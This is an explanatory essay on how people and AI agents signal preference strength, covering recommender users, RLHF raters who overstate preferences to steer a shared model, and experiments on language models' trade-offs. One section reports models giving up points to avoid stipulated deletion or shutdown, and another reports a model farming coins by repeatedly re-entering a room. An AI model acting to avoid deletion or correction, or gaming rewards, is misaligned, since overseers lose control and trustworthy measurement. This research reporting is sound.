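A listener who gets his own recommendations has to live with the results of exaggerating his tastes. Suppose he gets 20 songs a day, and the first jazz song is worth 5.5 more to him than the song it replaces, the second 4.5 more, and so on, falling by 1 each time. The sixth is worth 0.5 more, but the seventh is worth 0.5 less, so he does best with six jazz songs, which add a total of 18.

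The software has learned this and plays him six. Then a friend's band releases a jazz track that he finds dull, and he presses like out of loyalty. This takes him no effort, but the software treats it as a sign of much stronger interest and raises his daily jazz to 12 songs. The extra six are worth 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 less than the songs they replace. He loses 18 in all, so he is no better off than with no jazz.

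In the earlier rule *v* ≥ *cx* − *r*, the term *r* stood for what a sender gains from the reader believing him. For the listener who already has his six jazz songs, *r* is negative, and he would do better to look exactly as keen as he is.

He may still exaggerate if the software responds too weakly. If his honest behaviour brought only three jazz songs, they would add 13.5 to his day, and he could gain another 4.5 by exaggerating his interest enough to get six. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, describe a user like this, who wants more of some niche content and so watches and likes it more often than she would for its own sake. If the software responds too strongly and honest behaviour brings 12 songs, he gains by hiding part of his interest. In both cases he wants six songs, and once he gets them he has no reason to distort his behaviour further.

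This limit assumes that the listener can tell which of his clicks produced the extra jazz, and that he cares only about his own songs. The second assumption often fails, since a recommender also uses one person's likes to choose songs for others. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people, and 32 of them had tried to influence other people's feeds.

### Acting more like one's type

Haupt and colleagues find that users may distort their behaviour even when the platform's goals are the same as theirs. In their model, a new user first chooses among a range of content, and the platform then bases its recommendations on what she consumed. Users exaggerate whatever sets them apart from other groups. Those with minority tastes watch niche content they don't enjoy and skip mainstream content they would have enjoyed.

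Suppose a music service has to decide whether a new listener is a jazz fan or a pop fan, and starts with even odds. Pop fans enjoy 95% of current hits and jazz fans enjoy 85%. If everyone plays the hits they enjoy and skips the rest, a listener who plays a hit has a 47% chance of being a jazz fan, and one who skips it has a 75% chance. A jazz fan who cares enough about her later recommendations will therefore skip a hit she would have enjoyed.

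Now suppose that half of the jazz fans who would enjoy the hit skip it, and that the service learns from the new pattern. The chance of being a jazz fan drops to 31% for someone who plays the hit and rises to 92% for someone who skips it. A jazz fan who plays what she likes is now harder to recognise, so she has more reason to skip hits herself. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that, with two types of user, when one type distorts its behaviour, each of its members would do at least as well if they all stopped.

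This is consistent with the limit on exaggeration, because exaggerating her taste has a downside for the jazz fan. The service may conclude that jazz fans dislike hits and stop playing them to her. She accepts that because the alternative is a feed made for pop fans. Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms promise to ignore what people do with universally popular content, so that a jazz fan could play a hit without being mistaken for a pop fan.

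### Clicks, minutes and money

Haupt and colleagues argue that a like is better evidence of what a listener prefers than minutes of listening, the opposite of what we would expect if costs keep signals honest. When a platform learns from what people play, a listener has to choose between a song she enjoys now and better recommendations later. Clicking like involves no such choice, so they think a platform can use likes without allowing for strategic behaviour.

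A free message can be honest when sender and reader want the same thing, as when a diner orders the fish. But a listener may give a thumbs-up to a song they hate, as in the Blink-182 example, so a platform still can't assume that every like means the listener enjoyed the song. It has to know whether people press the button to praise a song or to ask for more songs like it.

The music experiment allows a rough comparison between clicks and listening time. People who read about likes gave about 80% more ratings than people who read about listening time. The spread of listening times differed by only about 40% between the same two groups, and that difference is less certain. These results are consistent with listening time being harder to distort than clicks, but the evidence is weak. Sessions lasted five minutes whatever people did, so staying with a dull song took no extra time and only meant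 missing the chance to hear a better one. The researchers also measured how much behaviour changed, but not how far it departed from what people really liked.

Outside the laboratory, playing music for a long time can take as little effort as clicking. One participant leaves playlists of a genre running for a day or two to attract similar songs, and another sometimes leaves the room while something plays. The platform therefore records hours of listening that nobody did.

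The experiment did not test purchases. A listener would buy an album just to influence the software only if he expected the better recommendations to be worth at least the price, and he could probably get much the same improvement by pressing like. A purchase is therefore likely to be better evidence than a like that he wants the album, although he may have bought it as a gift.

### Evidence from working platforms

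*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behaviour by users, if it existed at all, would be "relatively limited". The surveys suggest that it is common, but they do not show how much of anyone's activity it affects. The experiment shows a large effect just after people have read what the algorithm tracks. On a real platform they have to guess, and if they guess wrong, their efforts may have no effect.

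Behaviour that has a cause other than taste can still change what a recommender shows people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good that changed what users did. The recommender learned from the changed behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and people went on using the platform more after the campaign had ended. These users were not trying to train the recommender, but their feeds did not simply return to what they had been, so a platform can't count on users to undo every mistaken inference about what they like. Some may have come to enjoy the new feed, and others may never have noticed the change.

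## Raters who overstate their preferences when training a shared AI model

The jazz listener stopped exaggerating once the software played him six jazz songs a day, because the playlist was his alone. A company that builds a chatbot usually trains one model for everybody. When someone helps to train it, her feedback competes with other people's, so she may have to exaggerate a great deal before the model behaves as she would like, and the others have to use the same model.

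Most companies train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who are often paid contractors, see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program then gives every possible answer a score, called a reward, so that the scores fit the raters' picks as closely as possible. Finally, the company adjusts the model to produce answers with high scores. Some companies also ask raters how much better the chosen answer was, but the basic method uses only their picks.

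### Strength read from consistency

The program gets at strength indirectly, through the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If a rater values answer A at *r*_A and answer B at *r*_B, the model says that she picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

| Difference in value | Picks of A in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 62 |
| 1 | 73 |
| 2.9 | 95 |
| 5 | 99.3 |

On this view, a rater's choices are more consistent when her preference is stronger. A rater who truly values A over B by 0.5 should pick A 62 times in 100. If she picks it 95 times, the program estimates the difference at about 2.9, nearly six times the real one. She will rarely see the same pair of answers twice, but many pairs will differ in the same respect, such as politeness, and the program uses her choices among them to estimate how much weight she gives it.

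Overstating a preference takes no extra effort, since clicking A is as easy as clicking B. The rater may not even be lying. If she thinks polite answers are slightly better and picks the polite one every time, each pick is truthful, but the program estimates that her preference is strong. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a misreport by the whole pattern of a rater's picks, because a definition based on single answers could not separate manipulation from a rater correcting her own slips.

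Consistency is also a poor measure of strong preferences. A rater with a difference of 5 picks the option she likes less about once in 150 choices, and one with a difference of 10 does so about once in 22,000, so we can't tell them apart with any realistic number of questions. If a rater never picks the option she likes less, no finite difference fits her answers best, and the software assigns her the largest difference it allows.

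Honest raters differ in consistency for other reasons too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) studied raters who had judged how harmful various prompts were. The most consistent raters gave much higher harm ratings than the least consistent ones. In a simulation with few raters, using only the consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11. A trainer who gives consistent raters more weight in order to favor the people who care most may also make the model stricter without realizing it.

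### What a rater gains by exaggerating

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyze exaggeration in ordinary RLHF, which pools raters' picks without recording who made them. They assume that each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the trained model chooses between two answers with the probabilities implied by the fitted reward. Under these assumptions, the average outcome for each rater is the same as if the model chose a rater at random for each question and copied that rater's pick.

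Suppose one rater prefers A by 0.5 and nine prefer B by 0.5. If all ten are honest, the first picks A 62% of the time and the others pick it 38% of the time, so the model gives A about 40% of the time. If the first rater picks A every time, that share rises to 44%. She gains by exaggerating more, whatever the others do. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model.

The others can do the same. If all ten always pick their favourite, the model gives answer A 10% of the time, which is A's share of the vote, and nobody can exaggerate further. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF then becomes strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. Each rater controls only her own vote on each question, and she does best to vote for the answer she prefers.

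The vote does no harm here, because all ten raters care equally and nine of them want B. However, exaggeration helps lukewarm raters far more than passionate ones. A rater with a difference of 5 already picks her favourite 99.3% of the time and can add only 0.7 percentage points by exaggerating, while a rater with a difference of 0.5 can add 38. When everyone exaggerates, lukewarm and passionate raters make the same choices and can't be told apart, like job applicants once they all sent tailored letters.

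### One rater against nine

Other methods fit a separate reward for each rater, then combine the rewards, which keeps more information about what each rater wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can also manipulate two of these methods. In their simplest example, one rater cares only about one feature of the answers, say brevity, and another cares only about a second, say warmth. The model can behave in way *a*, which scores ½ on both features, or way *b*, which scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth.

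A method that maximises total value picks *a*, which is worth ½ to each rater and 1 in total, over *b*, which is worth ¾ in total. Suppose the first rater falsely claims that she dislikes warmth as much as she likes brevity. This makes *a* appear worthless to her, so its reported total falls to ½ and the method picks *b*. She gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second rater gets nothing.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that picks whatever is best for the worst-off rater. If the second rater now puts a weight of ½ on each feature, honest reports make *a* worth ½ to both raters and *b* worth ¾ to the first and ⅜ to the second, so the method picks *a*. The first rater can get *b*, which she prefers, by claiming to get nothing from *a*, because the method favors whoever seems worst off.

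Neither lie is a catastrophe. The third example in the paper is, and it turns on a feature that nobody cares about. With slightly simplified numbers, suppose that nine raters want accurate answers and give accuracy a weight of 1. A tenth wants the model to mention her football club and gives that a weight of 1. The model can behave in one of two ways:

| | Accuracy | Mentions of the club | Rhyme |
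|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhyming | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

The accurate model is worth 9.9 to each of the other nine raters, or 89.1 in total. The rhyming model is worth 0.1 to the tenth rater and nothing to anyone else. She can't win just by overstating her interest in the club, because even a weight of 9 would give the rhyming model a score of only 0.9. So she also claims to love rhyme, reporting a value of 10 instead of 0.1. With a weight of 9, the rhyming model now scores 90, and the method picks it. She gains 0.1, while the total value to all ten raters falls from 89.1 to 0.1.

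The damage depends on how much weight one person may claim. In the paper's version, each rater's limit is the sum of all the others' weights. If the limit here were 1, her love of rhyme would count for only 10 and lose. But a low limit would also prevent an honest rater who cared nine times as much as the others from showing it.

### Why no strategyproof method does well every time

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total value. With ten raters that is a tenth, and collecting more answers from each of them does not raise this limit.

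The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. When three or more candidates can win, the only voting rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying is a dictatorship, where one fixed voter's favourite always wins. (With two candidates, majority voting works.) Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning every election into a training problem. Candidates become ways for the model to behave, and voters become raters who each value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either obey one rater or only ever choose between the same two options.

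Suppose a method follows only the first of ten raters. Her favourite option is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. Her second choice is worth just under 1 to her and 1 to each of the other nine, who all like it best. The method picks her favourite, which has a total value of about 1, although her second choice has a total value of nearly 10. A method that only chooses between two fixed options fails when both are worthless to everybody.

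Drawing a rater by lot and doing what she wants is fairer. It is also strategyproof, since a rater who might be drawn has good reason to say what she really wants. But suppose each of the ten raters has a favourite that nobody else likes, and all ten share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, for a total value of about 1, instead of the shared second choice, which would total nearly 10.

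If no outcome is worth less than zero to anyone, a lottery among ten raters achieves, on average, at least a tenth of the value of the best outcome for the group. Each rater has a one in ten chance of getting her favourite, which is worth at least as much to her as the group's best outcome, so on average she gets at least a tenth of what that outcome would have given her. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure value relative to choosing between answers by coin toss, so outcomes can be worth less than zero to some people and the lottery has no guaranteed minimum. If one person has a great deal at stake and nearly everybody else mildly wants the opposite, the lottery can be worse than the coin toss.

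These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the lottery on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 people). It lost only a limited share of the best possible total, and less where majorities were larger. Cases where a few people cared enormously and the rest mildly disagreed did not generally arise. That is encouraging, but the researchers had to estimate how strongly people felt by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their choices. The model infers strength of feeling from how consistently people choose, so it could hardly have distinguished participants who cared enormously from those who cared a lot.

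### Taking the median

The impossibility result covers every possible set of options, so a method can avoid it by making an assumption about the options. The simplest example has options on a single scale. Suppose five people must agree on how formal a chatbot should be, and their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the company averages their answers, honest answers give 0.46. But the last person can report 3.1 instead, which raises the average to 0.9, her ideal.

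If the company takes the median, the middle report, the setting is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 whether the last person reports 0.9, 3.1 or a million, because she is above the middle in every case. She could change it only by reporting a number below 0.4, which would move it further from what she wants. The same goes for everyone else, so nobody gains by misreporting.

Restricting reports to the scale from 0 to 1 would also limit how far one person could move the average. The last person could then raise it only to 0.48. But the others would change their reports in response, until the two people who want more than 0.4 report 1 and the other three report 0. The average would then be 0.4, the same as the median, although everyone except the company would be misreporting their preferences.

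Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with a harder problem than this. Their model has many features, the raters have weights instead of ideal settings, and the program has to infer those weights from noisy comparisons. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in three steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make her answers most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), and mark out a region around them that very probably contains the weights she answered by.
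2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Because each rater's weights could lie anywhere in her region, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Judge each way the model could behave by the least favourable medians in that range, and choose the one that does best on this test.

The argument depends on the assumption that the model can move each feature up or down without affecting the others. If it can, it is best to push a feature all the way up when its median weight is positive and all the way down when it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so the raters are in effect voting on whether they want more or less of each feature. A rater who wants more politeness therefore gains nothing by claiming to want it ten times as much as she does.

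In practice, features often conflict. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. Raters in the impossibility proof also have to choose between fixed packages. The guarantees below do not apply where the model can't adjust features separately.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can make a weak positive weight look negative. With high probability, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is of the order of

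*κ* √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons each rater makes. (This leaves out a constant and a logarithmic term.) The factor *κ* is larger when her comparisons tell the program little about some of the things the model might do. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

Some exaggeration may remain, but it does no harm under these assumptions. A rater's best strategies keep the sign of every weight, and if she inflates a positive weight, she only makes it less likely that the program will mistake it for a negative one. The loss in average value compared with the best possible model is at most of the order of

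√(*d*/*k*) + *k* √(*d*/*n*),

again leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first part is the price of using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second part, from estimation error, grows with the number of raters unless each of them does more work. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons just to keep it level.

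The first part of that guarantee relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching the average as more raters join, which happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average but not if they are lopsided. Suppose that 70% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +4. The average is +0.5, so more of the feature would raise total value. But the median is −1, and would still be about −1 with a million raters, so the method pushes the feature down.

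The dial has the same problem. Suppose that each person's loss is proportional to the distance between the setting and their ideal, and that the last person cares ten times as much as anyone else, perhaps because she relies on the chatbot at work. At 0.4, the other four lose 0.4 between them and she loses 5. At 0.9, they would lose 2.2 and she would lose nothing, so the total loss would fall from 5.4 to 2.2. The median stays at 0.4 because it doesn't depend on how much she cares, which is also why she can't gain by exaggerating. If the company gave more weight to people who said they cared ten times as much, the others would soon make the same claim.

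### Paying for influence

Payments are one way to keep preference strength in the calculation. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups, such as the hospitals of one city, sharing the cost of adapting a language model. Each group reports how much it values every possible answer, and the provider trains the model to maximise the total reported value while keeping it close to the original model.

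The provider rescales each group's reported values, for example to add up to 1, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect. Groups can still gain by exaggerating the differences between answers. A group that values three answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 might report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that the model produces its favourite more often and its least favourite less. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group with any preference between answers gains from some misreport of this kind if it places at least a little value on every answer. They argue that the same is very likely when it places no value on some answers.

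One remedy for overstated preferences extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme from auction theory, in which everyone pays for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose three hospitals must choose between two versions of a model. The first values version A at 10 more than version B, and the other two value B at 4 and 3 more than A. The provider picks A, since 10 exceeds 7, and charges the first hospital 7, the total the others lose because it took part.

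The first hospital gains nothing by claiming 20, because its price depends only on the other two. If A were worth only 5 more to it, it would have to claim over 7 to win, and would then pay 7 for something worth 5. The payment separates strong preferences from weak ones by differential benefit, so we can believe the winner's report even though exaggerating it would have taken no effort.

This works as a measure of preference strength only if a pound matters equally to everyone. Sun and colleagues assume that it does, because they define each group's gain as the value it gets minus what it pays. Suppose instead that a rich rater wants A with a strength of 2 and a poor one wants B with a strength of 6, and that, on the same scale, a pound matters 0.1 to the rich rater and 1 to the poor one. The rich rater will pay up to 20 pounds and the poor one up to 6. The scheme picks A and charges the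 rich rater 6 pounds, although the poor rater wants B three times as much. The example of the retired man in the queue shows the same problem with hours instead of pounds.

A provider that knew how much a pound mattered to each rater could multiply the two limits by 0.1 and 1 and recover the true strengths, 2 and 6. But it doesn't know this, and if it adjusted for hardship, every rater would have a reason to claim to be poor. It also can't give the winner's payment to the loser as compensation. In the example, the winner pays whatever the poor rater says he would lose, so if the poor rater received that payment, he would claim a larger loss. Giving raters equal budgets of tokens would remove wealth from the comparison, but like the signals in medical hiring, the tokens would show only which issues matter most to each person.

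The objection is much stronger for a chatbot that serves the general public than for the customers Sun and colleagues have in mind, which are departments of one company. Those departments pay from budgets that the company sets, and it could give more to those with greater needs. Charging raters is also difficult in practice, because companies normally pay them. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payments are often impractical, so they looked for a method that doesn't use them.

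### Whether real raters do this

None of these papers reports real raters overstating their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues' work is mathematical and tests no human raters. Sun and colleagues found in experiments with real language models that raters could benefit from misreporting, but this doesn't show that anyone does it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states flatly that annotators "are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule", but supports this with another theoretical result.

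Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, standard RLHF acts like a Borda count, an election in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Someone who likes A best, B nearly as much and C least can help A by claiming to prefer C to B, which takes a point away from A's main rival. Unlike inflation by consistency, this tactic requires false answers.

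Most paid raters probably have little reason to exaggerate. A contractor may never use the finished model, may not know how the company combines the answers, and is one of many. In the earlier example with ten raters, the exaggerator moved the model by 4 percentage points. Among a thousand, she would move it by 0.04 points. Raters with a stake in the result, such as hospitals that share a model with their rivals or users who press the thumbs-up button in an organised campaign, are more likely to exaggerate. The listeners in the music-player experiment changed how they used the buttons when they read what the software counted, even though they had only a few song recommendations to gain.

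The checks that companies already run on raters would probably miss overstated preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), designers usually compare raters with each other or with answers the designers have labelled themselves, and they may drop a rater who gives too many unexpected responses. A rater who exaggerates a common opinion would pass these checks, while an honest rater with unusual tastes might fail them.

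Companies that learn from ordinary users have even fewer ways to check the feedback they get. *Users as Annotators* (2025) says that contracts and test questions are not feasible with anonymous users. It proposes showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and trusting the users who tend to prefer the better one. This should catch people who click at random, but someone who deliberately always picks the warmer answer would fail the test only if the better model was the colder one.

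An experiment like the one with the music player could test whether raters overstate their preferences. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the raters that the program treats consistent answers as a sign of strong feeling, and that they will use the finished model themselves. If those raters answered more consistently than the rest on questions where people usually have mild preferences, they would be either overstating their preferences or taking more care. To distinguish between the two, the researchers could promise some raters a bonus for careful answers and give them no say in the model.

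## AI agents that pay costs or appear to pay them

The raters who train a chatbot have preferences, which they may overstate. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to buy, book or negotiate for its owner, can also appear to want something badly, but it may be acting on its owner's wishes, on a tendency from its training, or on neither.

### Who goes without

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing time. When an agent writes ten pages of reasoning before it makes an offer, its owner or developer pays for that time. The agent itself gives something up only if its tokens are limited. If it has 10,000 tokens for two negotiations and uses 8,000 on the first, it has 2,000 left for the second. The split may therefore show which deal it favours, much as applicants show which hospitals they prefer when they can send only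 a limited number of signals.

A model gives up even less when it forgoes points in a game. In most of the experiments below, the points are only numbers in a prompt, and nobody is worse off when the model gets fewer of them. Forgoing them is still some evidence of a preference, because the model departs from an instruction to get as many points as it can, and developers train models to follow instructions.

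Training makes a model less likely to repeat a choice that passes up reward, so a model that kept giving up reward for an option would tend to stop choosing it and no longer display the preference. The model does not miss the reward as a worker misses wages. With a deposit, by contrast, the agent's owner puts up real money and loses it if the agent breaks an agreement.

| Cost | Who bears it | Do the agent's choices respond? | Could training produce the display without the preference? |
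|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and computing time | Whoever pays for the computing | Not tested in the experiments below | Yes, for example by favouring long answers |
| Points in a game | Usually nobody | In some models and some versions of the game | Yes, by imitation of how people write about pain or loss |
| Reward in training | Nobody directly, though the model changes | Yes, since training works through reward | Yes |
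| Owner's deposit | The owner | Not tested in the experiments below | Yes for the agent, but not for an owner who chose to risk the money |

A "yes" in the last column does not prove that the preference is missing. Natural selection shaped the begging of chicks, and a begging chick can still be hungry. But a full chick that begged as hard would have lost more than it gained, whereas developers do not usually penalise a model in training for displaying a preference it would not act on elsewhere. A useful test is therefore whether the tendency persists when the wording, task or cost changes. If it does, it can help predict what the model will give up, whether or not the model feels anything.

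### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from animal research, in which an animal may, for instance, put up with a worse temperature to reach better food. The researchers asked nine language models to pick 1, 2 or 3, told them they would receive that many points, and told them to get as many points as possible. With no other consequence, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then added that picking 3 would bring momentary pain, and gave its intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model could avoid the pain by picking 2 and giving up one point.

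On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ picked 3 points when the pain was low and mostly gave up one point when it was high. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 points by 0.06. Odds of 16 to 1 in favour at one level would become about even at the next and 17 to 1 against at the one after.

The results were less consistent on the verbal scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched, but GPT-4o no longer did so clearly, and Command R+ went back to taking the points when the pain was excruciating. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 tended to avoid pain whatever its intensity. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B, which also avoided pain, picking the painful option in only two of 897 valid answers. If a model always avoids pain, its choices show only that it would rather forgo one point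 than take even the mildest pain, not how much worse it ranks severe pain.

Nothing happened to any of these models when they picked 3. Keeling and colleagues concluded only that some models may represent in fine detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate a choice. They did not present the game as a test of whether models feel anything. Judging how much pain someone would bear for a prize does not require being in pain, as when a novelist judges this for a character.

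### Deletion, shutdown and free time

A threat of pain may not suit a system without a body. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the same game but replaced pain with five consequences that could apply to an AI system: less computing hardware, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. In a sixth version, the model could give up a point for free time. They tested eight models at 11 levels of each consequence, with 50 runs per level.

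In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the choices varied with the level more than chance would explain. The researchers counted only five as coherent, meaning the model's choices changed substantially and in one direction as the level rose. They found no trade-off in 26.

In the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking the points once the stated risk of deletion reached 50%, while Claude Opus 4.1 took them only when there was no risk. Opus 4.1 seems to have the stronger aversion to deletion, but its choices set only a lower limit on that aversion, because the most it could give up was one point. Opus 4.1 also showed no clear trade-off for any of the other five consequences, including shutdown, which a model that wanted to keep existing might also be expected to avoid.

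The count of five depends on a strict definition. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as the risk of deletion varied, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as a weak trade-off because the pattern was irregular. The choices changed with the risk, but were often too irregular to give a reliable estimate of how much risk the points were worth.

A model might also avoid deletion just to keep collecting points. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round. The resulting changes did not fit a simple strategy of protecting future points, but this does not show what the models were protecting instead.

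### Coins for favourite letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behavior. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, phrasing the question three ways and asking each version 100 times. When asked what they would like most, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

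Each model then explored four virtual rooms of 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering a room cost coins once the model had read four letters. The favourite room cost 20 coins, the critical one 2 and the other two 10 each, and the model had 200 to spend. In other sessions, the model earned coins for entering a room, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the critical one. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

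| Average letters read per session | Free entry | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, favourite topics | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4, criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, favourite topics | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4, criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read most about its favourite topics in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 had a much clearer favourite when entry was free, but almost no favourite once it had to pay, and it turned to the critical letters when reading them earned more. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite to begin with. With rewards on offer, it read 5.8 critical letters per session and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by repeatedly entering and leaving the room.

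The fees were a weaker test than a tenfold difference in price suggests. An agent paid once per visit and could then read as many of the 20 letters as it liked, and its first four letters were free. The coins bought nothing except entry, and the researchers point out that they never gave the agents a reason to save coins. An agent's willingness to spend them therefore doesn't show that it strongly wanted to read the letters.

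The agents also did not always understand what they were paying. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 did not understand that it could stay in a room after paying once. The rule *v* ≥ *cx* − *r* assumes that the sender knows what *x* is. Opus 4's choices are fair evidence of a tendency that matches its stated interests and persists when there is a small fee, but they do not measure how strong that tendency is.

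In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave these models and one other a 42-item questionnaire on well-being. The answers generally shifted when the researchers added instructions that did not change the meaning of the questions, such as to put a flower after every word, although some narrower patterns held. Tagliabue and Dung also note that Anthropic has published qualitative research on the welfare of its Claude 4 models and has given two of its models a tool for ending abusive conversations. Using the tool has a real effect, but the user loses the conversation.

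### When the money is the user's

Newer models seem to respond to prices more sensibly. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) had models vote on a yearly tax that would benefit a watershed. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes less often as the tax rose. At $3,000, Sonnet 5 voted yes 0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 8% of the time.

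In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), researchers asked models acting as personal assistants whether to accept money in return for an inconvenience to the user. Llama and Gemini models accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. These choices show how a model weighs money on a user's behalf, which may not match what the user wants, and they don't show what the model itself would give up. A negotiator dealing with such an assistant would conclude that the user hardly values her time, although she may never have agreed to the price.

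### Reading the tendency directly

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's tendency without putting any cost in its way. When a model has to answer with a single token, it gives each possible answer a score *z* and picks answer *i* with probability

P(*i*) = e^*z*ᵢ / Σ e^*z*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all the answers on offer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that economists use the same formula to describe choices between products. With two answers it is the Bradley-Terry model, but a researcher who can see the scores does not need repeated picks to estimate how strong a preference is.

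Every model in the study was averse to risk when measured this way. But the scores describe what a model does before it reasons about the question, and the study leaves open whether the same preferences persist after it reasons. An agent that writes a page of reasoning before each purchase may not act on these preferences.

Agreement between a model's words and its choices does not establish how strong its preferences are, because the same training could have produced both. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to choose the tasks for which they had reported more motivation, but that prompts designed to encourage or discourage them changed the reports. There is a similar dispute over *The Pain Axis* (2026), whose subtitle claims that language models represent harm to themselves "and act on it". Allchin and colleagues replicated its two-button experiment in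 a paper titled *Steering, not relief-seeking*.

### Giving up points in the last round

A repeated game with a known end shows what happens when *r*, the sender's gain from being believed, disappears. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating therefore earns a player 2 points less than defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 point less if the other defects.

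The models knew there would be ten rounds. In the first nine, a player may cooperate because the other player is likely to cooperate in return, so *r* is large. In the tenth, *r* is zero because no rounds remain. Across the cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Someone who saw only the early rounds might have thought the model valued cooperation for its own sake.

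Experiments have shown that some models give up points for an option even when doing so can gain them nothing in the game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as an end in itself, but allows that they may not have taken into account that the game was ending. The points were only numbers in a prompt, and the newest models played each game only once against each fixed opponent.

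An explanation of one model's behavior may not hold for the next version. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. An agent's owner could replace its model overnight, after a trading partner had learned to trust the agent.

### Messages between agents

Two recent studies show that language models respond to each other's free messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents, run on four small models, each play one of four games for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before every round. Agents switched between their two actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Pairs that exchanged messages also scored more points on average.

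Much of the effect came from two of the models, which alternated between the two actions almost every round without messages, even when one action was always better. Messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and increased it in five. Both agents knew all the payoffs, so neither had a hidden trait to reveal. The study shows that free messages can make behaviour steadier, but not that agents can use them to show how much they want something.

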